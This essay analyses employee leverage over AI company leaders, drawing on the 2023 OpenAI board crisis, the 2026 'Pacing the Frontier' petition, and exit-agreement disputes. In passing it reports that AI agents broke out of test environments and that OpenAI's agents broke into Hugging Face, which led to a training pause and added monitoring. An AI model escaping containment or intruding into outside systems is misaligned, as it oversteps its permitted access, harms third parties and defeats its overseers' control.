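Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute and that Nadella forced the board to act by guaranteeing everyone a job. Both can be true, and the order of events helps a little to separate their effects.

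Employees were already threatening to resign on Friday, before Microsoft had a plan. Scott knew about those threats when Microsoft set up its subsidiary, and Nadella later testified that the worst outcome would have been for "all these people" to leave for a competitor. So the staff influenced the board partly by frightening OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft could have withheld money or computing power from a board it disliked, but its products ran on OpenAI's models, and it would have gained little from a company without researchers.

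Investors' pressure was not enough by itself. The directors held out all weekend against Microsoft and the venture capital firms, and hired Shear despite them. They gave way about a day after nearly the whole staff had signed the threat to quit. In between, they also lost Sutskever's support. Three of the four remaining directors still opposed Altman's return, so they kept their legal majority, but they were now defending a decision that its best-known supporter had disowned.

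Sutskever's testimony is the most direct evidence of how the threat affected a decision maker. When a lawyer asked why he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal, he replied, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." But he was describing the effect of everything that happened that weekend, and did not say how much of the danger came from the staff and how much from the investors.

The three outside directors' behavior is harder to explain. They had no shares to protect, so the prospect of OpenAI becoming worthless should have worried them less than it would an ordinary board. Sutskever recalled Toner telling executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Microsoft's offer probably weakened that argument. The directors could have told themselves that they had stopped a dangerous company if the researchers had scattered, but if the whole team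 moved to Microsoft, the same people would build the same models under the same chief executive, outside the nonprofit's control.

Microsoft's offer to hire Altman's team made the staff's threat to quit more serious. It gave employees somewhere to go, and it meant the directors would lose what they cared about if they refused the staff's demands. But the offer put pressure on the directors only if the team was willing to move. Because the staff's pressure and Microsoft's depended on each other, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

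Microsoft's separate influence is easier to see in the choice of new directors. While Altman was negotiating on Tuesday, he consulted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about candidates. Scott replied "Strong strong no" to one, whom a less redacted version of the texts identified as Diane Greene, according to GeekWire. Greene had run Google's cloud business when it gave up Project Maven. Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" Summers and the other proposed directors. The employees had suggested Taylor and a former director, Will Hurd, in their letter, and Taylor was chosen. But nobody in the published texts proposed asking the employees to approve the final board.

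### A revolt on behalf of the chief executive

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and no court overturned their decision, but employees forced them to reverse it within five days by threatening to quit. The episode is evidence that legal authority alone is not enough to run an AI company.

Most employees worked for Altman rather than the board, and their 2023 letter was meant to restore the executive who set their priorities, approved their projects and would decide their future at the company. Signing it was the safe choice if he returned, but signing a letter against him would have been risky. If the staff had wanted Altman to cancel a product, the executives who led the signing in 2023 would have been the targets. Microsoft would probably not have offered jobs to 770 people to slow the development of models it was selling.

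Later events at OpenAI fit this reading. Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the ones they replaced. In 2024 the company closed her team, which prepared for highly capable AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. She testified that about half of her team left rather than take other jobs in the company. No mass threat to quit followed, and the company did not restore either team.

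Murati's name had headed the list of 747. She resigned in September 2024, on the same day as OpenAI's two most senior research managers, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*. Altman stayed and continued with plans to loosen the nonprofit's control. The departures show that the company could withstand losing several of its top technical people at once. They were not a failed threat, because the three made no public demand.

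The OpenAI employees who signed the joint letter on military limits in 2026 were in a weaker position than the staff who threatened to quit in 2023, because they were asking their chief executive to refuse a customer and had no job offer elsewhere.

### Twitter and Basecamp

Two other technology companies lost a large part of their staff in a few days without the leaders giving way.

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed its top executives and board, and in early November cut about half of its 7,500 jobs. On 16 November he told the remaining staff by email that they would have to be "extremely hardcore" and work long hours. Anyone who did not click "yes" by 5 p.m. the next day would leave with three months' severance pay. Between 1,000 and 1,200 people refused, or roughly 30 percent of the remaining staff, according to estimates at the time.

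Musk kept the ultimatum but made one concession, relaxing his ban on remote work shortly before the deadline. He also met some important engineers to persuade them to stay. Twitter shut its offices for several days, and many users expected the site to fail. The site had several outages over the following months but kept running, and Musk continued to cut jobs until about 1,500 people were left the next spring. The company also lost about half of its advertising revenue, though advertisers mostly objected to how Musk ran the site, not to the shortage of engineers.

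Basecamp was a much smaller company, with 57 employees who made project-management software. In April 2021, after a painful internal argument about a list of customers' "funny" names, its founders banned political and social discussion on the company's internal systems. They offered up to six months' pay to anyone who wanted to leave. About a third of the staff accepted within days of a tense meeting, including the heads of design, marketing and customer support. Jason Fried, the chief executive, apologised for the turmoil and wrote that the new policies would stand. The company hired new people and kept releasing products.

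These departures did both companies some harm, but their leaders had invited employees to leave. Musk wanted a smaller workforce, so many of the resignations saved him money. In the bargaining model, the cost of replacing those employees was close to zero or even negative, so he had no reason to concede however many of them left. Basecamp's founders did not want to lose a third of their staff, but by offering severance they had accepted in advance that some people would go. Employees at neither company signed a joint promise to leave unless the leaders met a stated demand. Each person decided alone whether to take the money, and the leaders learned the total only when it was too late to bargain over it.

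### What made the difference

| Condition | OpenAI, 2023 | Twitter, 2022 | Basecamp, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-unanimity | 97 percent threatened to leave | About 30 percent left | About a third left |
| A ready employer for all | Microsoft offered everyone a job | None, and other technology companies were cutting staff | None, but up to six months' pay |
| Speed | The staff organised before the board could rebuild | Musk gave people less than two days | The founders made their offer within days |
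| A leader to rally round | Altman | None | None |
| Divided opponents | Sutskever changed sides | Musk decided alone | The two founders agreed |

Three cases cannot show which of the table's five conditions were essential to the outcome at OpenAI. Five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and three cases cover at most three of them. Nearly all the conditions were present at OpenAI and absent in the other two cases, so several explanations fit.

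All three disputes peaked in under a week, so speed does not distinguish them well, but the hurry benefited different sides. It helped the staff at OpenAI, because the directors had no time to recruit new researchers or explain themselves, and employees had no time to back out of their promises. At Twitter, Musk benefited, since his deadline left employees no time to find one another, agree on a demand or look for work.

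Near-unanimity mattered at OpenAI because the demand required the directors to give up their seats and take back a man they did not trust. A demand that was easier to grant would need fewer people behind it. At the earlier figure of $5 million per departure, an executive who would lose $2 billion by delaying a product should give way once more than 400 people are certain to leave, which is a minority in a company of several thousand. Near-unanimity also makes it impractical to replace or punish the objectors, but a small team with rare skills may have the same protection.

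A ready employer and a leader seem to matter more than sympathy, partly because they solve practical problems. Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's staff, so they had much less to lose by leaving. Altman gave people with different motives a single demand, and someone to work for if the directors refused it. Twitter's staff had neither a leader nor a ready employer. The company's former chief executive had already gone, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, had announced 11,000 job cuts a week before Musk's email.

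The directors' inexperience also helped the organisers. Nadella called the dismissal "amateur city" in court, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, and Sutskever called the process rushed. The board had not prepared its main investor, won over its interim chief executive or given the staff a reason to trust it. If it had published its evidence on the Friday, it might have faced a smaller revolt. An owner like Musk would not have needed to persuade anyone.

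### If staff opposed a model release

Most of the conditions that helped OpenAI's staff in 2023 would be harder to meet if an AI company's chief executive wanted to release a model that many employees considered unsafe.

A threat to quit over a model's release is unlikely to get near-unanimous support. In 2023, affection for Altman, the share sale, fear for the company and pressure from managers all encouraged OpenAI employees to sign. In a dispute over a release, the last three would probably discourage them from signing. A delay might send customers to a rival, employees would own stock that the release could make more valuable, and their managers would be working towards the launch date. Those who signed would mostly be people who believed the model was dangerous.

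A single employer could no longer hire the whole staff so easily. Microsoft's $25 billion estimate was 29 percent of OpenAI's $86 billion valuation. At a company worth $1 trillion, the same proportion would be about $290 billion. The true proportion would probably be lower, since companies sell more stock to investors as they grow, but very few employers could pay even a third of that. Rivals would still compete for the best individual researchers. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that when OpenAI was in trouble, Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the pay of anyone who left. But a rival that wanted these researchers for their skills might have them build a similar model.

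The chief executive would also control the timetable. Once a company has trained a model, it needs relatively few people to release it, so a walkout the week before the launch might come too late and would damage the next model more than the one in dispute. Unlike the dismissal of an executive, which a board can reverse, publishing a model for anyone to download is permanent. Employees would do better to threaten to quit during training, when the company still needs most of them, but they may not yet know how the finished model will behave.

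Employees might find a leader in a chief scientist or head of safety who refused to approve the release, particularly if the company dismissed that person. Such a leader would probably have less support from investors than Altman did, because the delay would cost investors money.

Divided leadership is the condition most likely to be met. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust exist partly so that someone other than investors and executives can insist on caution. If directors ordered a delay and the chief executive resisted, employees who opposed the release could side with the directors by threatening to leave. OpenAI's old board had the legal power to act in 2023 but almost nobody to carry out its decision. Staff could help directors enforce a delay they already had the legal power to order, which is much easier than stopping a united leadership by themselves.

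A real test of whether a collective threat to quit changes decisions would need employees to want something that their chief executive did not. For example, most of the team that trains a company's main model could say, well before the launch, that they will resign unless the company postpones the release until the model passes a named safety test. The result would be clearest if customers, investors and the government were not also asking for a delay. If the company postponed the launch, and internal messages showed that executives had planned to go ahead until they received the threat, employees would have constrained executives they worked for. If the company released the model anyway, the number of employees who resigned would show whether the executives had correctly judged that most would stay or had accepted losing them.

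A second dismissal would also be informative, for example if the board of an AI company removed a chief executive for insisting on a release and explained why. If most of the staff kept working, they would have helped to enforce a limit on executive power. If they signed another letter demanding the executive's return, directors at other companies would have good reason to doubt that they could ever use their power to dismiss a chief executive.

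## Whether employees push for restraint

A walkout over an unsafe model would need employees who want their company to slow down, and there may not be many. Staff may want to move as fast as their chief executive, or faster. If they want to move faster, giving them more power would make the company less cautious.

Most people who think building very powerful AI is reckless do not apply for jobs building it. Those who do apply tend to enjoy the work, and a pause would stop the experiments they came to run. Some also want to hurry for moral reasons, because they expect AI to speed up medical research and think more people will die if it is delayed. Engineers who want to see whether the next model works also usually do not have to answer to regulators, courts and angry customers, as a chief executive does.

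Researchers have left companies in order to go faster, and Noam Shazeer used the kind of leverage that the bargaining model describes to do so. Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind modern language models, quit Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had built. They founded Character.AI, and in 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back.

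The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI also fits this view. While a share sale was pending, employees forced out most of the directors who had tried to restrain the chief executive. Employee letters against military contracts are weak evidence against this view, because an engineer can object to arming drones and still want to train the next model without delay.

### Shares and the price of caution

Stock grants at American technology companies commonly vest over about four years. Suppose an engineer is granted $8 million of stock that vests in equal instalments, and she leaves after 18 months. She keeps $3 million and gives up $5 million, or $10 million if the company's value has doubled since she joined. Rapid growth therefore makes leaving more expensive, and few people leave before any of their shares have vested, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic.

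Vested shares in a private company are still hard to sell, because the company usually decides when staff may do so. Fortune (2025) described company-run share sales as an important way for start-ups to keep talented people. In the OpenAI sale it covered, only current and former employees with at least two years' service could take part.

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to HODL FM, citing the Wall Street Journal. They received about $11 million each on average, and more than 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion (Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*).

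Anthropic's employees have been more reluctant to sell. In a company-run share sale that ended in April 2026, they offered fewer shares than investors wanted to buy, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026). They may have expected the price to rise, or had tax reasons to wait. Either way, they kept more of their wealth tied to Anthropic's success in the months before it went public.

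Once a company is listed, employees can sell their shares to anyone, usually after a waiting period, and can see every day what the shares are worth. Before its listing, Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees to sell through trading plans set in advance, according to AskFuzz, which cited an article in The Information. Such plans are meant to prevent insider trading, but they would also stop an employee who discovered a serious fault in a model from quickly selling her shares before telling anyone. She would therefore have a financial reason to hope that the fault stayed secret until her next sale.

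Owning shares can also make risks look attractive. Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests would raise a company's value by 3 percent if nothing went wrong, and wipe it out if the model caused a disaster. A shareholder who cared only about money would gain on average from skipping the tests if the chance of disaster was below about 2.9 percent. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so the calculation is the same whether the disaster would harm a thousand people or a billion.

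But an employee with nearly all her savings in one company should be more afraid of that gamble than an investment fund with stakes in hundreds. And once she has sold $11 million of stock, she has enough money to risk annoying her managers or to resign. Share sales may keep people in their jobs while making them less obedient, and the totals alone don't show which effect is larger.

### What AI researchers have told surveys

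The main surveys of AI professionals cover researchers in general, not the staff of the leading companies. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied, or 17 percent of those invited. Of these, 58 percent strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons. About two-thirds thought AI safety should have a higher priority, but wanting more safety research is different from wanting slower progress.

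In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those they contacted. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. Yet 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. These answers imply that at least a third of the researchers wanted more safety research but no slowdown.

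That is the best survey evidence for the sceptical view. The question assumed that all projects would slow equally, which removed the usual objection that a rival would get ahead, yet only about a third of respondents wanted to slow down. But 85 percent of the researchers did not reply, and the margin between "faster" and "slower" was so narrow that a small difference in who chose to answer could have reversed it. The survey also predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

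The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in late 2024 and published the results in April 2025. About 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about 40 percent of those at private companies. People who trust AI companies may be more likely to join them, or people may become more trusting after they join. Either would make employees less inclined than university experts to restrain the companies.

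### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They added that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone.

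The signers asked only that the American government back international work on the technology and institutions the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or ask anything of their employers.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees added 533 of the signatures, OpenAI employees 330, Google employees 191 and Meta employees 62. The total on the organisers' site was 1,171 the next day and had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

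Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a rough estimate by Andrew Trask of what share of each company's staff had signed by the evening of 28 July, using headcounts from LinkedIn:

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

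The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind. Even at Anthropic, nine in ten employees had not signed, though a petition cannot show how many of them disagreed with it.

Senior people were much more likely to sign. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, along with several of his co-founders. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had not signed when the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed the names in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

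The signers agreed on the request but disagreed about whether AI development should be slowed or stopped. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Leo Gao of OpenAI called for a coordinated slowdown to avoid catastrophe, and his colleague Micah Carroll thought that even an indefinite ban might soon be necessary. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, signed but opposed any attempt to stop AI development. Peter Wildeford, a policy adviser who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

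The statement's wording made this breadth possible. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, complained that the statement was too soft and should have mentioned an option to *stop*. Mowshowitz sympathised but thought that many people would not have signed if it had included that word. If he was right, the 1,324 signatories want a way to slow AI development to exist, but fewer of them would support using it.

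The statement is still evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view, because people who wanted to go as fast as possible would have had little reason to ask for a way to slow down. Anthropic's staff had held on to their shares in April and were the most likely to sign in July, so people can evidently own valuable stock and still be concerned about speed. They gave up little by signing, though, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would leave Anthropic's lead intact.

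Many employees may want the whole industry to slow down without wanting their own company to slow down alone. Astral Codex Ten guessed that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10 percent, since its researchers and computing power would go elsewhere. An employee who believed this could be very worried about AI and still oppose a pause at their own company. Giving such employees more power would not slow their company, although it might make the company lobby harder for an agreement to slow the whole industry.

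### Did the staff persuade their leaders?

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI progress might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive had signed. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published its report (ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)).

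One interpretation is that employees influenced their leaders. At least 1,134 of the 1,324 signers had added their names by the end of the day the companies endorsed the petition, so most did not wait for official approval. Amodei's name was missing when Astral Codex Ten's author first saw the list, and appeared later that day. Altman said in a podcast released the same Tuesday that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", close to the signers' own phrase. He may have known that the petition was circulating among his staff and been responding to it.

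There is better evidence that leaders and staff already agreed. Anthropic had called for global coordination on 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, wrote that OpenAI had already said democratic processes, not individual laboratories, should decide the pace of progress. Astral Codex Ten suggested that Amodei may have delayed signing so that his employees would not feel pressed to follow him. The organisers might also have kept the petition from him until they published it.

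Astral Codex Ten credits two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, with organising the statement. It also gives a 30 percent chance to a theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it and wanted it to look like a grassroots effort, partly to avoid trouble with competition law. That is a guess, but the companies did stand to benefit, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and a government slowdown of all of them would prevent that.

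Google and Meta employees provided about 250 signatures on the first day, including some from senior executives, but neither company endorsed the statement in the first days. Petitioners got public support from the companies whose leaders had already been saying similar things. Petitioners also made up a smaller share of the staff at Google than at Anthropic or OpenAI, so weaker pressure could explain part of the difference in how the companies responded.

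On the scale of effects, an endorsement counts as changed wording at most. Critics noted that executives who signed could slow down their own companies (Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026)). The signers replied that they wrote to Washington because slowing down alone would achieve little. But in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", because China would not (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

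The statement may have influenced employees more than executives. Once the chief scientist has signed, a junior researcher can raise the subject in a meeting without seeming disloyal. Yet nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names, even though their leaders publicly agreed with them. An anonymous petition that the company opposed would probably reveal more about what staff believe.

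### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Three weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued smaller training runs, other research and product work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development because of safety concerns.

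This changed what the company did, which is the fourth level on the scale. OpenAI reported that the change brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

OpenAI said it slowed down mainly because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. This policy, most of which dates from 2023, committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the decision did not result from one incident alone, according to The Deep View.

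The dates make it unlikely that the statement caused the pause. OpenAI had stopped some work immediately after the break-in, and Altman mentioned a pause in training in the podcast released the day the employees published their statement. The company reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra on 7 August. It did not mention pressure from staff in its account of the decision, though a company would have little reason to publicize it.

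The most direct suggestion that employees mattered comes from an outsider, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom. He argued that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Several prominent people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had signed the July statement. Several people at OpenAI said the break-in had shocked and unsettled the company (The Information's *Why OpenAI’s Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees*). A chief executive in that position would have reason to worry about resignations. But Freedman did not describe any threat that Altman had received, and nobody has published one.

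Anthropic's behaviour that month also suggests staff opinion was not the deciding factor. Its employees had signed the statement at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Yet a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. In February it had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By early September both companies had slowed some work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of Guidelight, called such changes a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

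Employees contributed to OpenAI's pause through their ordinary work. Staff had helped write the Preparedness Framework years earlier, and staff tested Astra against it. If they had set the threshold higher or played down the results, Altman would have had a weaker reason to stop. Counting petitions would miss this kind of influence, which also depends on leaders continuing to follow the framework. OpenAI was rewriting it that August.

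### Asking staff what they would give up

A confidential survey of whole companies could show whether employees are more cautious than their leaders. An outside body, such as a university, would need to run it so that managers could not see individual answers. Executives should answer the same questions, because cautious employees cannot restrain leaders who are equally cautious.

Questions put to employees should be about particular decisions, because a general one such as "Should AI development be safer?" is too easy to agree with. For example, employees could be asked whether their company should delay a named model for three months until it passes a specified test, first assuming that rivals delay too and then assuming that they don't. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much of the support for "Pacing the Frontier" depends on everyone slowing down together.

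The survey should also test how much money employees would give up for the delay. Researchers could randomly tell some employees that the delay would reduce the value of their shares by 1 percent, and others 10 or 30 percent. If support fell from 60 percent to 15 percent as the loss rose, the sceptics would be largely right about money. If support hardly changed, the sceptics would have to rely on the other explanations, such as enthusiasm for the work. People may exaggerate what they would sacrifice when the question is hypothetical, so the results would give an upper limit on what they would actually give up.

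OpenAI's two-year rule makes it possible to test, with real money at stake, whether unsold shares keep employees quiet. Employees who had worked there for 25 months at the time of the 2025 sale could take part, while those with 23 months could not, and the two groups were probably much alike in other ways. If those who could sell were later more willing to sign petitions, raise safety concerns or resign, that would suggest the shares had this effect. The groups might be too small for one sale to give a clear answer, but OpenAI has held several.

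OpenAI's internal messages from the week after the break-in could show whether any researchers refused to continue training or threatened to leave, and whether executives discussed this before they paused the work in August. Anthropic's records from February would be just as informative, because its leaders were loosening a restraint at the time. If many employees objected and the company went ahead anyway, the employees wanted more caution than their leaders did but could not get it.

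## Whether leadership can silence or dismiss those who object

Employees may want more caution than their leaders do and still keep quiet, because those who object can lose their jobs or shares, or be taken to court. Leaders control much of that risk. They can dismiss objectors, use contracts to bar employees from speaking out, threaten to take away shares that people have already earned, close the forums where staff talk, or tell staff too little for them to object in time. Most of these measures also have innocent uses, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping offices open, so outsiders often struggle to tell discipline from retaliation.

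### Dismissals at Google

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They wanted Google to end Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of the protesters that evening. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. The organisers put the total at about 50.

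Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed had personally taken part in disruptive activity inside its buildings. The organisers replied that some were bystanders. Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects employees' right to act together. Project Nimbus continued after the dismissals.

Dismissing 50 people, fewer than three in every 10,000 Alphabet employees, did Google little harm, and much less than giving in would have. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract did not allow Google or Amazon to shut down their services in Israel or deny them to particular government bodies.

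Dismissals probably matter most for their effect on the employees who remain. In Granovetter's threshold model, an engineer who would once have joined a sit-in after 20 colleagues had joined might now wait for 200. The dismissals did not end protest at Google, where about 1,000 employees still signed the letter against classified military work in 2026, but they may have pushed employees towards safer forms of protest.

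Employees who challenge a dismissal can wait years for a result. Google dismissed the engineer Laurence Berland in 2019, and a labour board official later alleged that this was retaliation for opening documents and calendars that Google had made available to staff. Fortune (2021) reported that the two sides settled in 2021 on undisclosed terms and that Google denied wrongdoing. Another case began in 2016, after Google-owned Nest dismissed a worker for complaining about its management on Facebook. It ended about seven years later, according to Semafor's *Google reaches $27 million settlement in case that sparked employee activism*. Settlements like these may make managers more careful, but they come too late to affect the decision that employees were protesting.

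### Closed forums and withheld information

The Google employees who organised against Project Maven in 2018 could reach thousands of colleagues through internal mailing lists and an internal social network. Google has since closed both. It described the network's closure in 2023 as a move to its newer chat product. In 2019 it also told staff to avoid "a raging debate over politics" at work and cut its weekly all-staff meeting to once a month. Sundar Pichai said it cut back the meetings because of leaks and low attendance.

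These explanations are plausible for a company that had grown so large, but the closures also made it harder for objectors to find each other. An employee who would sign a petition once 100 colleagues had signed can't do so without knowing it exists. In 2026, some DeepMind researchers had not heard of the letter against classified work.

Managers can also restrict what employees discuss in the forums that remain. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting. She told Breese that a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about the project in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a policy against "aggressive language".

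Google did have to withdraw one restriction. In August 2024, after the company lost an antitrust case over its search engine, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told all staff to "refrain from commenting on this case, both internally and externally". The Alphabet Workers Union complained to the labour board and later announced a settlement in a statement, *Google tells staff they can discuss the DOJ's antitrust case*. According to PYMNTS, Google told staff that it would no longer enforce overly broad limits on discussing the case. The union could rely on a federal law that protects collective action over working conditions, but that law would have helped Liguori less.

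Leaders can also avoid objections by not telling staff their plans. In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign its 2026 deal with the Pentagon. The employee doubted this and sent a proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but it produced no results before Google signed.

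The managers may have believed what they said, since people who run an AI laboratory may not know what its parent company is negotiating. But employees who trusted them lost the weeks when an objection was most likely to work. Google was about to sign by the time about 600 people wrote to Pichai.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, risked losing their vested shares (San Francisco Chronicle, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he described as 85 percent of his family's wealth.

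Quartz reported that OpenAI told CNBC it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provision that allowed the company to do so. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature, though he may have signed them without reading them closely.

A threat like this can work even if no one carries it out. If a former employee has $2 million of vested shares and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing them all for criticising the company, speaking out has an expected cost of $200,000, and most people have little to gain from a critical interview. OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, but that could not reassure people who did not know it, and the secrecy of the agreements made it hard for them to share what they knew.

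Less than a week after Vox's first article, OpenAI told staff that it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Kokotajlo kept his shares.

This was a reversal on the scale of effects, and it covered old agreements as well as new ones. Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the policy, but OpenAI had other reasons to drop it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had resigned that same week, and researchers with offers from several companies might have avoided one that could take their shares. OpenAI also gave up little, because it said it had never used this power.

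### DeepMind's lifelong clause

Some of DeepMind's British employment contracts contain a similar non-disparagement clause, which bans employees from criticising Google for life, even after they leave. Employees accept it when they join, at a point when objecting might mean losing the job offer. Liguori broke hers in October 2026.

She had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, which she came to see as "building the nice face of the devil". Biddle (2026) described in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* how she used sick leave and holiday to stop working when Google's deal with the Pentagon became public in April. She formally resigned on 20 October, published her farewell letter to colleagues and gave interviews to the BBC and others. Breese reported that she had been ready for Google to dismiss her, but thought the risk of a lawsuit "is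 different".

Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clauses, some referring to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Washington Post that if the clause could not be enforced, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

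At the start of November, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a spokesperson said Google had recently removed the lasting ban from new recruits' contracts and that employees could raise safety concerns internally. But existing employees' contracts stayed the same. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) reported that workers wanted the wording itself removed because an executive's assurance left them uncertain about what they could say.

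Google does not appear to have amended those contracts yet. On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company was "looking to" change them retroactively, and credited Liguori's campaign. Until Google changes them, a former employee would have to rely on the assurance. A court might hold Google to it, but litigation could be expensive, and a later executive might take a different view.

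| Group | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New recruits | Their contracts no longer ban criticism after they leave |
| People who have left | Google has said it will not enforce the ban |
| Current staff on older contracts | The ban remains in writing, though Google is considering removing it |

This is still a substantial result for one departing employee, and it counts as "changed terms" on the scale. She fairly clearly contributed to it, since colleagues looked at their contracts because of her and the executive gave the assurance two weeks after she resigned. The change for new recruits is harder to attribute to her, because Google said only that it was recent.

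Liguori lacked the leverage that the bargaining model describes, because she worked on electricity rather than Google's Gemini models and the company could manage without her. But suing her would have embarrassed Google. A court case against a new mother who had resigned over a war would have publicised her criticism and tested whether the clause was enforceable. Like OpenAI in 2024, Google could give way without losing much.

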